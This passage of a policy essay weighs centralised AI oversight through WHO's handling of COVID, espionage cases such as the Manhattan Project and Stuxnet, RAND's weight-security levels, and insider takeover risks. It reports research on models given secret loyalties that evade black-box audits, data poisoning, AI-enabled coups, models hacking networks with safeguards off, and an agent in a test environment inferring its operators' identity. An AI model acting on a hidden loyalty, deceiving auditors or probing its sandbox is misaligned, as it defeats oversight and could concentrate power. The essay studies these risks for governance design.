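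If China had captured WHO, its influence should have lasted and been visible even when WHO had no data to gain by deferring. Funding gives little support to the idea of capture, since the United States was the largest donor, at about $450 million a year, and China gave roughly a tenth as much. CIDRAP's *WHO pushes back on accusations as COVID-19 remakes Ramadan* reported that about 15 American officials were working inside WHO's Geneva operations that spring, so Beijing could hardly have run the agency unobserved.

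The WHO's later record is also evidence against capture. In March 2021 Tedros disputed a finding about the virus's origin that suited China. In May 2022 he called China's "zero COVID" policy of suppressing every outbreak unsustainable, and Chinese censors removed the comment from social media. The head of a captured agency would not have said that two weeks before standing for re-election. Tedros won a second term that month, and his main sponsors were Germany and other European countries, not China.

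WHO's dependence on China explains its behavior better than capture does. Dependence accounts for why officials said different things in public and in private, which capture does not, and for why WHO's tone changed once it had less to lose. It also accounts for the trip to Beijing, where WHO got China to agree to an expert visit. But the bargain was bad for everyone else, because other governments read WHO's statements as assessments of the danger and could not know that parts of them were meant to please China. Adam Kamradt-Scott, a global health scholar, told the AP that China might have thrown WHO out if it had pushed too hard, but he also thought that Tedros had gone too far and damaged the agency's credibility.

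WHO's weak legal powers explain why it had to ask China for cooperation rather than compel it, but they don't explain everything WHO said. No rule required Tedros to praise China's transparency. He could also have declared an emergency on 23 January even though half the committee had doubts. He did something similar in July 2022, when he declared mpox an emergency although most members of another committee opposed it.

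### What Brundtland did about SARS

WHO's legal powers were even weaker in 2003, when its regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Gro Harlem Brundtland, the Director-General and a former Norwegian prime minister, nevertheless issued global alerts about SARS. Fidler (2003), in *Developments involving SARS, International Law, and Infectious Disease Control*, found no clear legal basis for them.

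On 2 April 2003 WHO advised people to postpone trips to Hong Kong and neighbouring Guangdong province, the first time it had given such advice because of a disease (PBS NewsHour, *Travel Warning Issued Due to Flu-Like Illness* (2003)). Five days later Brundtland said publicly that China should have let WHO's experts into Guangdong sooner. She also sent experts to Taiwan over China's objections, she later recalled (Shih, *Brundtland recalls WHO’s defiance of China on Taiwan* (2018)). Later that April China dismissed its health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and began reporting many more cases.

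This comparison is evidence that WHO could have behaved differently in 2020, but Brundtland's position was easier in several ways. SARS had been spreading in China since November 2002, and by April WHO had good data from Hong Kong, Singapore, Vietnam and Canada, which it did not depend on Beijing for. She spoke about eight weeks after China first reported the outbreak to WHO, and after China had let its team into the country. According to VOA's *China's Cooperation on SARS is Improving, Says WHO* (2003), she called the current cooperation good in the same remarks. She was also about to leave office and did not need anyone's vote. In January 2020 WHO had known of the outbreak for only a few weeks, nearly all the patients were in China, and Tedros could expect to stand again in 2022.

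The difference in tone still looks too large for circumstances alone to explain. Eight weeks into the 2020 outbreak, after the expert team had visited, Tedros was still praising China. The best reading of the evidence is that dependence pushed WHO towards deference and that Tedros chose to go further than it required.

Governments responded to the events of 2003 by giving WHO more authority, with limits. WHO's staff drafted a resolution that would have let its teams carry out studies on the spot after merely "informing" the government concerned. The version that member states adopted left those words out. The 2005 regulations gave WHO a legal basis for declaring emergencies but, as the Independent Panel noted, also set conditions that its Director-General had to meet first.

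### The search for the origin

After 2020 WHO tried criticizing China, but that did not get the data either. In January 2021 Tedros publicly complained that China had delayed a team sent to study the virus's origin. The team eventually spent four weeks in Wuhan, working alongside Chinese scientists. The team received summaries of the earliest cases but not all of the underlying records, and the two groups' joint report called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". On the day the report was published, Tedros said that this possibility needed further investigation. In July 2021 WHO proposed a second phase of the study that would include audits of Wuhan's laboratories, and China refused.

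WHO appointed a new expert group, which reported on 27 June 2025. It judged that most of the available evidence suggested that the virus passed to people from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and safety conditions in the city's laboratories. China had not supplied these, so the group could not investigate or exclude a laboratory leak.

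So China's government still held the evidence about the virus's origin and could refuse to share it without penalty. Brundtland's bluntness may have worked in 2003 because it came with a travel warning that cost Hong Kong and Guangdong money, and because people in other countries were already falling ill. By 2021 WHO had no comparable way to pressure China.

### New rules and an American exit

Member states amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect in September 2025. The amendments created a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing one, although the emergency committee that met in January 2020 had asked for one below it. WHO's experts still need a country's consent to enter. The United States rejected the amendments.

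In May 2025 the World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for pandemics and sharing vaccines. Countries can't join it until they finish its annex on exchanging samples and genetic data of dangerous viruses for a share of the resulting medicines. Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for the annex and now aim for May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). In September 2026 they were still discussing which viruses it should cover, which laboratories and databases would take part, and whom its advisory group would report to (Ramakrishnan, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026). A finished annex would make it harder to justify a delay like the one in January 2020, but like the rest of the treaty, it would rely on governments to comply.

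The American withdrawal took effect in January 2026. WHO cut its 2026–27 budget by 21 per cent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and lost about a quarter of its staff, according to 林 (2026), *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but 17 months later Newtalk could find no record of payment. Taiwanese media have an obvious interest in that story, though The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) also found that China's voluntary donations were low in 2025.

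China now pays the most in membership dues and has nominated a health official, Song Li, to succeed Tedros in 2027. The United States will have no vote in that election. It left WHO partly because its government believed China had too much influence there, but its departure removed the member best able to limit that influence. In Randall Stone's account of the International Monetary Fund, a powerful state gets its way because it could leave, and a state that has already left can no longer use that threat.

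### An inspectorate that has to ask

WHO first asked China for details on 1 January 2020 and first reached Wuhan 19 days later. An AI authority would be in the same position if it needed a government's permission to visit a data centre, as the authority in MIRI's draft would for surprise inspections in the United States or China. It would also have less time, because in 19 days a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could complete about sixteen training runs of the size that the draft would ban.

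WHO did best when it had information that China did not control. It learned of the outbreak from a news report, a neighbour's email and a local bulletin, and it learned that the virus had left China when Thailand reported the first case abroad on 13 January. Inspectors of AI could similarly use chip sales, electricity consumption and satellite images to find a large data centre without the owner's help. These sources would not show what the chips were computing, so inspectors would still need to get inside.

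An AI oversight authority would benefit from having different officials negotiate access and write its public assessments. At WHO, the same few people did both, so readers could not separate the findings from the diplomacy. The authority could also routinely publish the date of every request and refusal, so that reporting a refusal would not look like an attack on the country concerned.

The more important change would be to set the penalty for refusing inspectors in advance. The Independent Panel wanted WHO to assume the worst about a new respiratory virus until the evidence showed otherwise. An AI treaty could likewise assume the worst about any country that kept inspectors waiting for more than a few days, and stop its chip deliveries. Inspectors would then not need to flatter governments to gain access. But whoever had captured the authority could exploit this rule by asking to see a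 rival's most secret military data centre, which no government would open, and treating the refusal as proof of guilt.

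## Does putting everything in one place help foreign spies?

A foreign intelligence service could steal from a central AI authority or its sanctioned developer, most obviously by copying a model's weights. It could secretly alter what the authority sees or decides, for instance by disguising a forbidden training run as ordinary work. It could also use the authority's access to spy on the laboratories and countries under inspection. Merging several AI projects into one would probably make theft harder for criminals and weaker states, but it may not stop the strongest intelligence services, which would have more reason to try. Central inspection adds a separate problem, because spies could exploit the inspectors' access to every laboratory even if the authority had nothing worth stealing.

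### Spies in the Manhattan Project

The best-documented theft of secrets from a single guarded project is Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, divided the work into compartments so that people knew only what their own jobs required. Most of the workers enriching uranium in Tennessee did not know what they were making.

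Compartments suit factories better than design teams, whose members need to know how the parts fit together. At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, Robert Oppenheimer insisted that scientists discuss problems across divisions, and Groves reluctantly agreed. The two most useful Soviet sources worked there.

Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain, began reporting to Soviet intelligence in 1941 while working on the British bomb project. He reached the United States in late 1943 with a British team, and the Americans relied on Britain's vetting. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction starts. In June 1945, weeks before the first test, he gave a courier a description of the plutonium bomb, including its main dimensions. Theodore Hall, a physicist who had arrived at Los Alamos at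 18, approached Soviet officials in late 1944 and told them about implosion. Both men acted out of conviction. Soviet officials could check the two accounts against each other, which mattered because Lavrenty Beria, who oversaw the Soviet bomb project, suspected that the Americans were planting false information.

American codebreakers later found traces of both men in wartime Soviet telegrams. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, after about eight years of spying. Prosecutors never charged Hall, partly because a trial would have revealed the codebreaking. As far as historians know, the project kept its secrets much better from Germany and Japan, which had no sympathisers with access to them. It also kept them from most American politicians. Harry Truman learned the details of the bomb only after he became president in April 1945, by which time Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports about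 it for more than three years.

The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA had thought mid-1953 the most likely date, but it had also underestimated Soviet industry, so its error doesn't measure what the spies contributed. In 1951 a committee of the US Congress estimated that espionage had saved Moscow at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), put the saving at one to two years. Soviet physicists tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in 1951, which fits his estimate. The main Soviet obstacle was obtaining uranium and building the industry to turn it into plutonium, and spies could do little about either.

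A thief who copied a model's weights would not face that obstacle, because the weights are the finished product. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites a reported training cost of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent for about every 750 words. The thief would also need the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but could perhaps work it out from the weights. A stolen model would soon be out of date, though, unless the thief could improve it.

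To do that, the thief would want the laboratory's methods, which are harder to guard than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that such knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that some of it can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Fuchs and Hall passed on this kind of knowledge. The technical body in MIRI's draft treaty would collect the code and methods behind every medium-sized training run in the member countries, so one well-placed source there could learn what would otherwise take a source in each laboratory.

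### Listening through the overseers' equipment

Telephone companies have had to build surveillance access into their networks for decades, and foreign services have repeatedly made use of it.

Telephone exchanges contain functions that let police listen to a suspect's calls with legal authority. The exchanges that Ericsson supplied to Vodafone Greece included these functions. Around the time of the Athens Olympics in August 2004, somebody installed hidden software that switched them on and copied the calls of about 100 people, including the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, to a set of prepaid mobile phones. Staff saw no sign of the taps because Vodafone had not bought the program that managed the functions and recorded their use.

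Ericsson's engineers discovered the intrusion after an update to the intruders' software disrupted text messages in January 2005. Vodafone removed the software within days of learning about it, so investigators lost their best chance of tracing the listeners. In 2015 a Greek judge issued an arrest warrant for an American who had reportedly worked for the CIA, but no court has convicted anyone.

In late 2024 US officials disclosed that hackers linked to the Chinese government, whom Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. They took call records in bulk and listened in on some people in government and politics. They also copied information about surveillance that American courts had ordered, which could tell Beijing which of its agents the FBI was watching. An AI authority's equivalent would be its list of suspected data centres and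 planned inspections. A government that could read that list would know when to move its chips, and might work out which of its own citizens had reported it.

A spy service can secretly own the company that supplies its targets' equipment. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss manufacturer of cipher machines. They had its designers weaken many of the machines so that they could read the messages. More than 120 governments bought from the company, in many cases because it was based in a neutral country. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. Most employees didn't know who owned the company, including a salesman whom Iran jailed for nine months in 1992 on suspicion of spying. Customers had been suspicious for decades, but journalists published the full story only in 2020.

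American agents had also hidden listening devices in the UN's monitoring equipment in Iraq. An AI inspectorate would be an attractive target for similar spying, since few companies could make devices that check what a data centre is computing, and governments might well prefer a supplier from a neutral country. Members would have to be able to take the devices apart and study the designs. They would also need an independent record of every use, kept by people who don't operate the system, which the Greek exchanges lacked.

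### Changing what the inspectors see

An intelligence service that can read a monitoring system can sometimes also falsify its data. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged roughly 1,000 uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran around 2009 and 2010. Meanwhile, it showed operators recorded readings from normal operation, and they spent months looking for faults in their own machinery.

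The same method could hide a forbidden training run from an AI authority, or make a rival's ordinary work look forbidden so that honest officials would unknowingly shut down a data centre on a foreign government's behalf. The second use may be worth more to a hostile state than stolen weights. Such deception would be considerably harder if the authority measured each site in two separate ways, such as through the chips' own reports and the building's electricity use, because the intruder would have to falsify both consistently.

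Foreign spies might also tamper with the sanctioned model. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), its October 2025 work with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggested that attackers may be able to corrupt a model through its training data more easily than researchers had believed. If everyone used the same model, a hidden change would reach them all, and outsiders would have no rival model to check it against.

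### RAND's five levels of security

RAND's 2024 study is the usual starting point for discussing the security of model weights. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, nearly all of which attackers had already used against other targets. Many involve no hacking, such as bribing or blackmailing an employee, having a spy apply for a job, or pressuring the organisation through an investor or supplier. A defence against one method does little against the others, so a laboratory with excellent software security can still lose its weights to a bribed engineer.

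The study defines five security levels (SL) by the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. A laboratory must meet all the lower levels before it can claim a higher one.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres |
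| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Joint approval for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading intelligence services | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, eight layers |

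The distinction between SL4 and SL5 matters most for a central project. The leading services can mount more than a hundred ordinary operations a year, but RAND expects only a handful of top-priority ones, in which a team studies one target for as long as it takes. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

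Limits on outgoing data exploit the defender's one physical advantage, the enormous size of the weights. Copying five terabytes through a link restricted to 100 kilobytes a second would take about 19 months. But the same link could carry only about 16,000 English words a second, far too few for a popular commercial service. The experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are practical. They also disagreed about whether the number of people with access to the weights must fall to the low tens, which some thought essential and others found unnecessary or unworkable. They agreed on very little about stopping the most capable attackers. Some believed that SL3 was enough against anyone, while others believed that no defence would seriously hinder the best state intelligence services.

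### Where the developers stand

Anthropic is the easiest developer to place on this scale because it has published more about its weight security than most. In May 2025 it activated its stricter ASL-3 protections, partly to prevent the theft of weights. Its earlier safety policy had envisaged moving to security close to RAND's SL4 as its models became more dangerous. Anthropic revised the policy in February 2026, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that SL4 now appears only as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections, but argued that a company that took very costly precautions alone would fall behind less careful competitors.

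*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's report, describes protections that cover criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic said no frontier developer meets the higher standard of covering those attackers too. It expected the incentive to steal weights to grow because companies are closing the easier ways of getting at a model's abilities.

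One of those easier ways is distillation. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese laboratories it accuses of copying its models. Distillation works on any model whose answers are sold to the public, so even the best physical security for a single project's weights would not prevent it.

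OpenAI has said less about theft. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) rated a model "Critical" for hacking ability, the first time the company had done so. OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks to harden its systems after agents in an earlier test broke into another company's systems. The changes included tighter isolation and network controls, which were meant to contain OpenAI's own models and prevent misuse but would also hinder a thief.

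Work on the highest security level is at an early stage. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), published in May, is a first attempt to turn RAND's description of that level into requirements for data centres. In July, *AI Security Priorities* (2026) still listed protecting weights from the strongest attackers among the hardest problems in the field, and warned that a successful theft could wipe out years of technological advantage.

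AI is making attacks cheaper. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every completed run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the quickest run at about $50 of computing. No defenders were watching the network, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards. Ordinary users can't switch those off, but an intelligence service with its own model or a stolen one could. Defenders can use the same models to look for weaknesses first, as AISI did with its own research platform. A large, well-funded project may benefit from this if it fixes the weaknesses it finds faster than attackers find others.

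Overseers need protecting as well. AISI must test models with their safeguards off, and in October 2026 it published an update on securing the place where it does so, acknowledging that work remained. Earlier that year, an AI agent that AISI had put in an isolated environment on its platform still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. The American testing centre would have to protect the secrets of companies that spend billions, on a much smaller budget than its British equivalent has.

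### One project or several

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson weigh the case for merging Western AI projects. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and perhaps fewer models to guard. It would have more money than any one company, and probably the help of government security agencies. But foreign governments might think the United States was trying to dominate, and so attack harder and sooner, before the defences were ready. Hadshar and Davidson concluded that theft would become more difficult but more tempting, and they could not tell which effect was larger.

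Merging projects reduces the number of security systems, but the number of people and buildings to protect depends on the projects' total size. If three laboratories with 100 employees each became one national project with 1,000, a foreign intelligence service would have more than three times as many people to approach. The same total staff and equipment would be easier to defend under one roof, as critics point out, but a government that merged the laboratories to beat China would be unlikely to keep the total the same.

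People who favour merging also argue that several projects are only as secure as the weakest. The strength of this argument depends on how much the projects have in common. Suppose that each of five laboratories has a 10 per cent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. If the laboratories share so much equipment and software that one flaw exposes them all, the chance is 10 per cent. The true figure lies somewhere in that range, and a single project would make a theft less likely if its own risk were lower. For five companies that rent the same cloud servers and buy the same chips, the figure is probably some way below 41 per cent.

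This calculation treats every theft as equally bad. Hadshar and Davidson thought a laboratory's defences need only be good enough, and that the US government could provide or require strong security for several projects, though they admitted they were not security experts. Two years later, no developer meets the highest standard, and under the voluntary approach Anthropic has made SL4 conditional on what others do. A law could still require SL4 of every developer at once, which would remove competition as an excuse without merging any projects.

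Stealing a model can save a country no more time than it is behind. MIRI estimated that China was about six months behind in late 2025, so stealing the best American model then would have saved it about six months. If the much larger training runs planned for Forethought's Intelsat for AGI worked, the lead would grow and a theft would be worth more. Governments left out of the project would also see it as less like a company and more like the Manhattan Project.

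The effect of centralisation on theft probably depends on who the thief is. Better defences would put model weights out of reach of criminals, terrorists and most states. China has far more skill and a stronger motive, so Hadshar and Davidson expected centralisation to do more to limit the spread of dangerous models in general than to prevent Chinese theft. Some readers objected that making theft more expensive should discourage China too. It should, a little, but the expense of a large operation is small to a government that believes its security depends on the result.

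Attacks that arrive before the defences would now do real damage. By late 2026 a developer had rated a model's hacking ability as critical, before anyone had reached the level of security that could protect it from the strongest states. In 2024 it was still reasonable to object that early models were too weak for their theft to do much harm.

Most of this argument depends on the authority replacing the separate projects. A regulator that leaves them in place gives spies an additional target, because the companies still hold their weights and the regulator may now hold copies too, as MIRI's technical body could on request. In 2014 and 2015, hackers stole the records of more than 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management, which kept security clearance files for much of the federal government in one place. American officials blamed China. An AI regulator can avoid some of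 this risk by testing models on the developer's own machines and taking away only the results. Spies would then have less to steal from it, although they could still try to recruit its inspectors.

### What would decide it

The most important unknown is how hard foreign services are already trying to spy on the leading laboratories. If the laboratories are among the handful of targets that get a top-priority operation, merging them would add little motive, and the better defences would be almost entirely a benefit. If they still face only ordinary operations, merging could raise the danger by a whole level on RAND's scale. Counterintelligence agencies may know which is true, but the public evidence doesn't show it. RAND warns that most attacks by the strongest states never become public, so a lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that these states aren't trying hard.

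Governments could test the defences directly by building one site to the draft SL5 standard and hiring the same team to try to steal dummy model weights from it and, with permission, from several existing laboratories. The team should include people who apply for jobs, offer bribes and impersonate suppliers, since tests that use only hacking would miss much of what an intelligence service does. If the new site withstood the attacks and the laboratories could not reach its standard within a year or two, that would be a good argument for merging. If the laboratories could match it, the security case for a monopoly would mostly disappear.

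The risk of theft would also depend on where the project is and how many people need access to the weights, because a few dozen would be far easier to watch than a thousand. RAND's security levels assume a foreign thief, and RAND cautions that weights are much harder to protect in a country whose own intelligence services operate against domestic organisations. The partners in an international project would therefore have to consider the host government as a possible thief, which is one reason Forethought would divide the encrypted weights among them.

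## Could a few insiders take control of the authority or its sole developer?

A few insiders could steal from an AI authority or its sanctioned developer, or misuse its powers for private ends. Seizing control of a powerful institution, or of a country, has always taken many more people. Some researchers worry that AI could do the work of those additional people. Nobody has attempted such a takeover, so the concern is based on an argument about future AI systems and on the record of older agencies whose leaders and staff abused secret powers.

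### Why seizing power takes many people

On the night of 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers hung back, parliamentary staff blocked doors with furniture, and 190 legislators got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag the legislators out.

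A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police, clerks and technicians, any of whom can refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025) that AI could remove this protection by replacing these people, which could let a very small group or even one person seize power, including in an established democracy. Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, describes the threat as humans using AI to stage a coup. AI that seized power for itself would be a different problem, though some of the same safeguards would help.

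Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors: AI workers loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties built into AI, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. A sole sanctioned developer would worsen all three.

### AI staff loyal to one leader

A company or ministry that replaces its employees with AI has to decide whose instructions the AI follows. The simplest choice is the person in charge, who could then have an illegal order carried out without involving anyone who might refuse it, resign or call a journalist.

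Employees can resist their leaders only while the leaders need them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The staff won because OpenAI could do little without them and because another employer wanted them. Employees would lose the first advantage if AI could do their work, and the second if one developer had a legal monopoly on frontier AI. The OpenAI employees used their power on the chief executive's behalf, so staff power doesn't always restrain the person at the top, but a board or a president would have to take it into account.

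Developers can train AI to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, as a conscientious employee would. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, asks this of the model, noting that such seizures have historically needed the cooperation of many people. But whoever controls the training can remove that refusal or keep a private version of the model without it. If there is only one developer, customers who found out would have no competitor to switch to.

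### Hidden loyalties

An AI system has a hidden loyalty if it secretly advances one person's or group's interests while appearing to serve everyone. Openly obedient AI staff would alarm people who looked at the organisation chart, but a model with a hidden loyalty could pass its tests, be deployed in ministries, armed forces and the oversight authority, and act on that loyalty only when it mattered. If the model also helped to train its successors, it might pass the loyalty on.

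Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested whether auditors could detect a secret loyalty in an AI model. They gave small, openly available models a hidden loyalty to a particular politician. The models acted on it about 70 per cent of the time in certain narrow circumstances, and otherwise behaved almost exactly like the originals. The auditors could question and prompt the models but could not look inside them. They detected nothing until they knew which politician the models served, even when they already knew what triggered the behaviour. Once they had the name, direct questioning exposed the loyalty in at most 17 per cent of answers (five out of thirty). An automated auditing tool did no better without the name.

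Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model read samples of the data and picked out the planted examples even when they made up only about 3 per cent, though with more false alarms. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which three teams that could examine a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden aim, while a fourth team that could only talk to the model failed.

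These experiments were small, and a well-funded conspirator would presumably hide a loyalty more carefully than researchers who wanted to measure it. Auditors should still insist on seeing the training data, but the people best placed to plant a loyalty are also best placed to withhold or edit that data.

The 17 per cent figure applies to each answer, so an auditor can improve the odds of detection by asking again. Even if only 3 per cent of answers exposed a loyalty, 100 independent attempts would have about a 95 per cent chance of exposing it at least once, though a model that evades one question may well evade the next. With a sole developer, auditors could also guess the name, since only a few directors and politicians would be in a position to install a loyalty. Any positive result would need checking by hand, because even an unaltered small model often gave answers that looked loyal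 when Lamerton and Roger supplied both the name and the trigger.

The experiment also depended on AI from several companies, which a monopoly would rule out. The models under test came from the Chinese company Alibaba, Anthropic's models checked the data and judged the answers, and a model from Elon Musk's xAI wrote the test conversations. Auditors of a sole developer would have to search its AI for loyalties using either that same developer's AI or much weaker tools.

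### Exclusive access to the strongest systems

The leaders of an AI project can use a new model before anyone else knows what it can do. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about superhuman ability in hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion. A project that serves millions of customers has enough chips to run an enormous number of AI workers. A director could divert some of those chips for a few weeks, and the public would notice slower service at most.

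Competition limits the advantage of a secret lead. If a rival company is six months behind, its defences will soon catch up with the leader's attacks. A ban on frontier training outside one project would widen that project's lead every year. Anyone with sole use of its newest model would then face banks, ministries and armies protected only by older versions, or by nothing comparable.

*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends that developers give several outside parties access to their strongest systems, and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers. A legal monopoly is compatible with the first recommendation but rules out the second. The partners in an international project could share access to its models, but they would all rely on the same developer.

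### Insiders at the authority

The staff of an authority that trained no frontier models could still become dangerous, even though the authority would not be the first to use a superhuman system. To review every large training run, the authority would need AI to read code and logs, and the best AI would come from the companies under review. A hidden loyalty in that AI could make it overlook one company's violations.

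The authority's staff would also know more secrets than anyone at a single laboratory. If a few officials copied the code that MIRI's technical body would collect, and found a friendly government with spare chips, they could combine methods that no single competitor has. MIRI's ban would make them more dangerous in one respect, because everybody who obeyed it would have stopped advancing.

Insiders can abuse a kill switch without using any AI. An official who can shut down a data centre that hospitals and banks rely on can demand money, silence or promotion by threatening to do so. Requiring several people to approve a shutdown would help, provided that they don't all depend on the same director for their jobs.

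### Hoover's FBI

An official who wants control of a surveillance agency may prefer staying in office to staging a coup. J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and its predecessor from 1924 until he died in 1972. A Senate committee led by Frank Church investigated the FBI and other intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It found that FBI headquarters held more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files, and that the bureau had once listed at least 26,000 people to round up in a national emergency.

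Between 1956 and 1971 the bureau also ran COINTELPRO, a secret programme that disrupted people's lives as well as watching them. Headquarters approved more than 2,300 operations, including forged letters meant to break up marriages, tips to employers to get people dismissed, and attempts to set rival groups against each other. In late 1964 the FBI sent Martin Luther King a recording from microphones hidden in his hotel rooms, with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion that he kill himself.

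Politicians had reasons not to interfere. According to the Church Committee, every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Nixon's permitted agencies to handle essentially political intelligence. President Johnson had FBI agents report on civil rights activists at his own party's convention in 1964. Presidents also knew that Hoover collected compromising information about public figures. Hoover probably believed he was protecting the country, and the bureau caught many real spies and criminals. But he used much of its power against people he disliked, and he kept control of it under eight presidents, whether or not they tried to manage him.

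Burglars exposed COINTELPRO, an FBI programme that had run for fifteen years without any overseer discovering it. On 8 March 1971 eight activists, whom the FBI never caught, broke into a small FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and sent stolen documents to journalists. Hoover ended the programme within weeks. One document carried the unexplained word "COINTELPRO", and Carl Stern, a television reporter, sued the government to find out what it meant. He obtained the first explanatory memos in December 1973.

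### The NSA staff who spied on lovers

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications. In 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden gave journalists many of its secret documents, the Wall Street Journal reported that some NSA employees had used its systems to spy on people they were romantically involved with. Senator Charles Grassley asked for details, and the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, replied in September that investigators had confirmed 12 cases of deliberate misuse since the beginning of 2003.

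The cases came to light in different ways:

- An employee stationed abroad looked up the phone numbers of nine foreign women between 1998 and 2003, and listened to some of their calls. Investigators found out only because one of the women, who worked for the US government, told a colleague that she suspected him.
- In 2004 another employee admitted to the agency's security staff that she had targeted a foreign number she found in her husband's phone, because she thought he was unfaithful.
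- In 2005 a member of the armed forces searched for six email addresses belonging to an American former girlfriend on his first day with access to the system. An audit caught him four days later.

Several of the employees resigned or retired before the agency could punish them. Twelve cases in a decade is few for an agency with tens of thousands of staff, but the count includes only abuses that someone noticed or confessed. The system worked best when it logged each search and someone else reviewed the log soon afterwards. An AI authority could similarly log every time someone views a developer's code and have an independent reviewer check the log. But these employees acted out of jealousy or curiosity and made little effort to hide what they did. Organised insiders would try harder to hide their abuses, and might control the log.

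### Kokotajlo's case against secrecy

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argues more broadly against building the most powerful AI out of public view. He expects the leaders of whichever project first builds AGI to want to keep it secret for months, because they will fear a public backlash, a shutdown and faster competition. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the AI was safe, and a similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

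Kokotajlo thinks the insiders would probably end up with superhuman AI that only seems to share their goals. Even if the AI did share their goals, they would hold unprecedented power. They might intend to give up that power, but fear prosecution for the risks they had already taken and ask the AI how to avoid being prosecuted.

He also explains why involving the president might not help. If a project's leaders hid it from the president, a whistleblower could prompt the government to act against them. But if they had already persuaded the president that the work was vital and had to be hidden from China, the president would regard a whistleblower as a traitor. A sanctioned project would have this protection from the start because a government would have set it up, and that government could probably prosecute employees who talked.

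Kokotajlo once favoured secrecy because he thought openness would speed up the AI race and responsible people should win it. He changed his mind because he came to think that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that even well-meaning leaders would be tempted to abuse their power. As a compromise, he proposes keeping the model weights secret but publishing the rest of what outsiders need to judge the project. Developers would disclose their internal models' test scores and publish their argument that those models are safe. They would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access and let employees criticise the safety argument without management's approval.

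He concedes that this would tell hostile governments some things sooner, but argues that China would probably learn them by spying anyway. That argument is weaker for a central project with much better security than today's laboratories. More usefully, his proposal separates holding a copy of the model, being allowed to use it, and knowing what it can do, which secrecy rules often lump together. A project could limit access to the weights to a few dozen people, as some of RAND's experts advised, and still let thousands of scientists query the model, although some of them would probably try to copy its abilities by distillation.

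### Three dismissals at OpenAI

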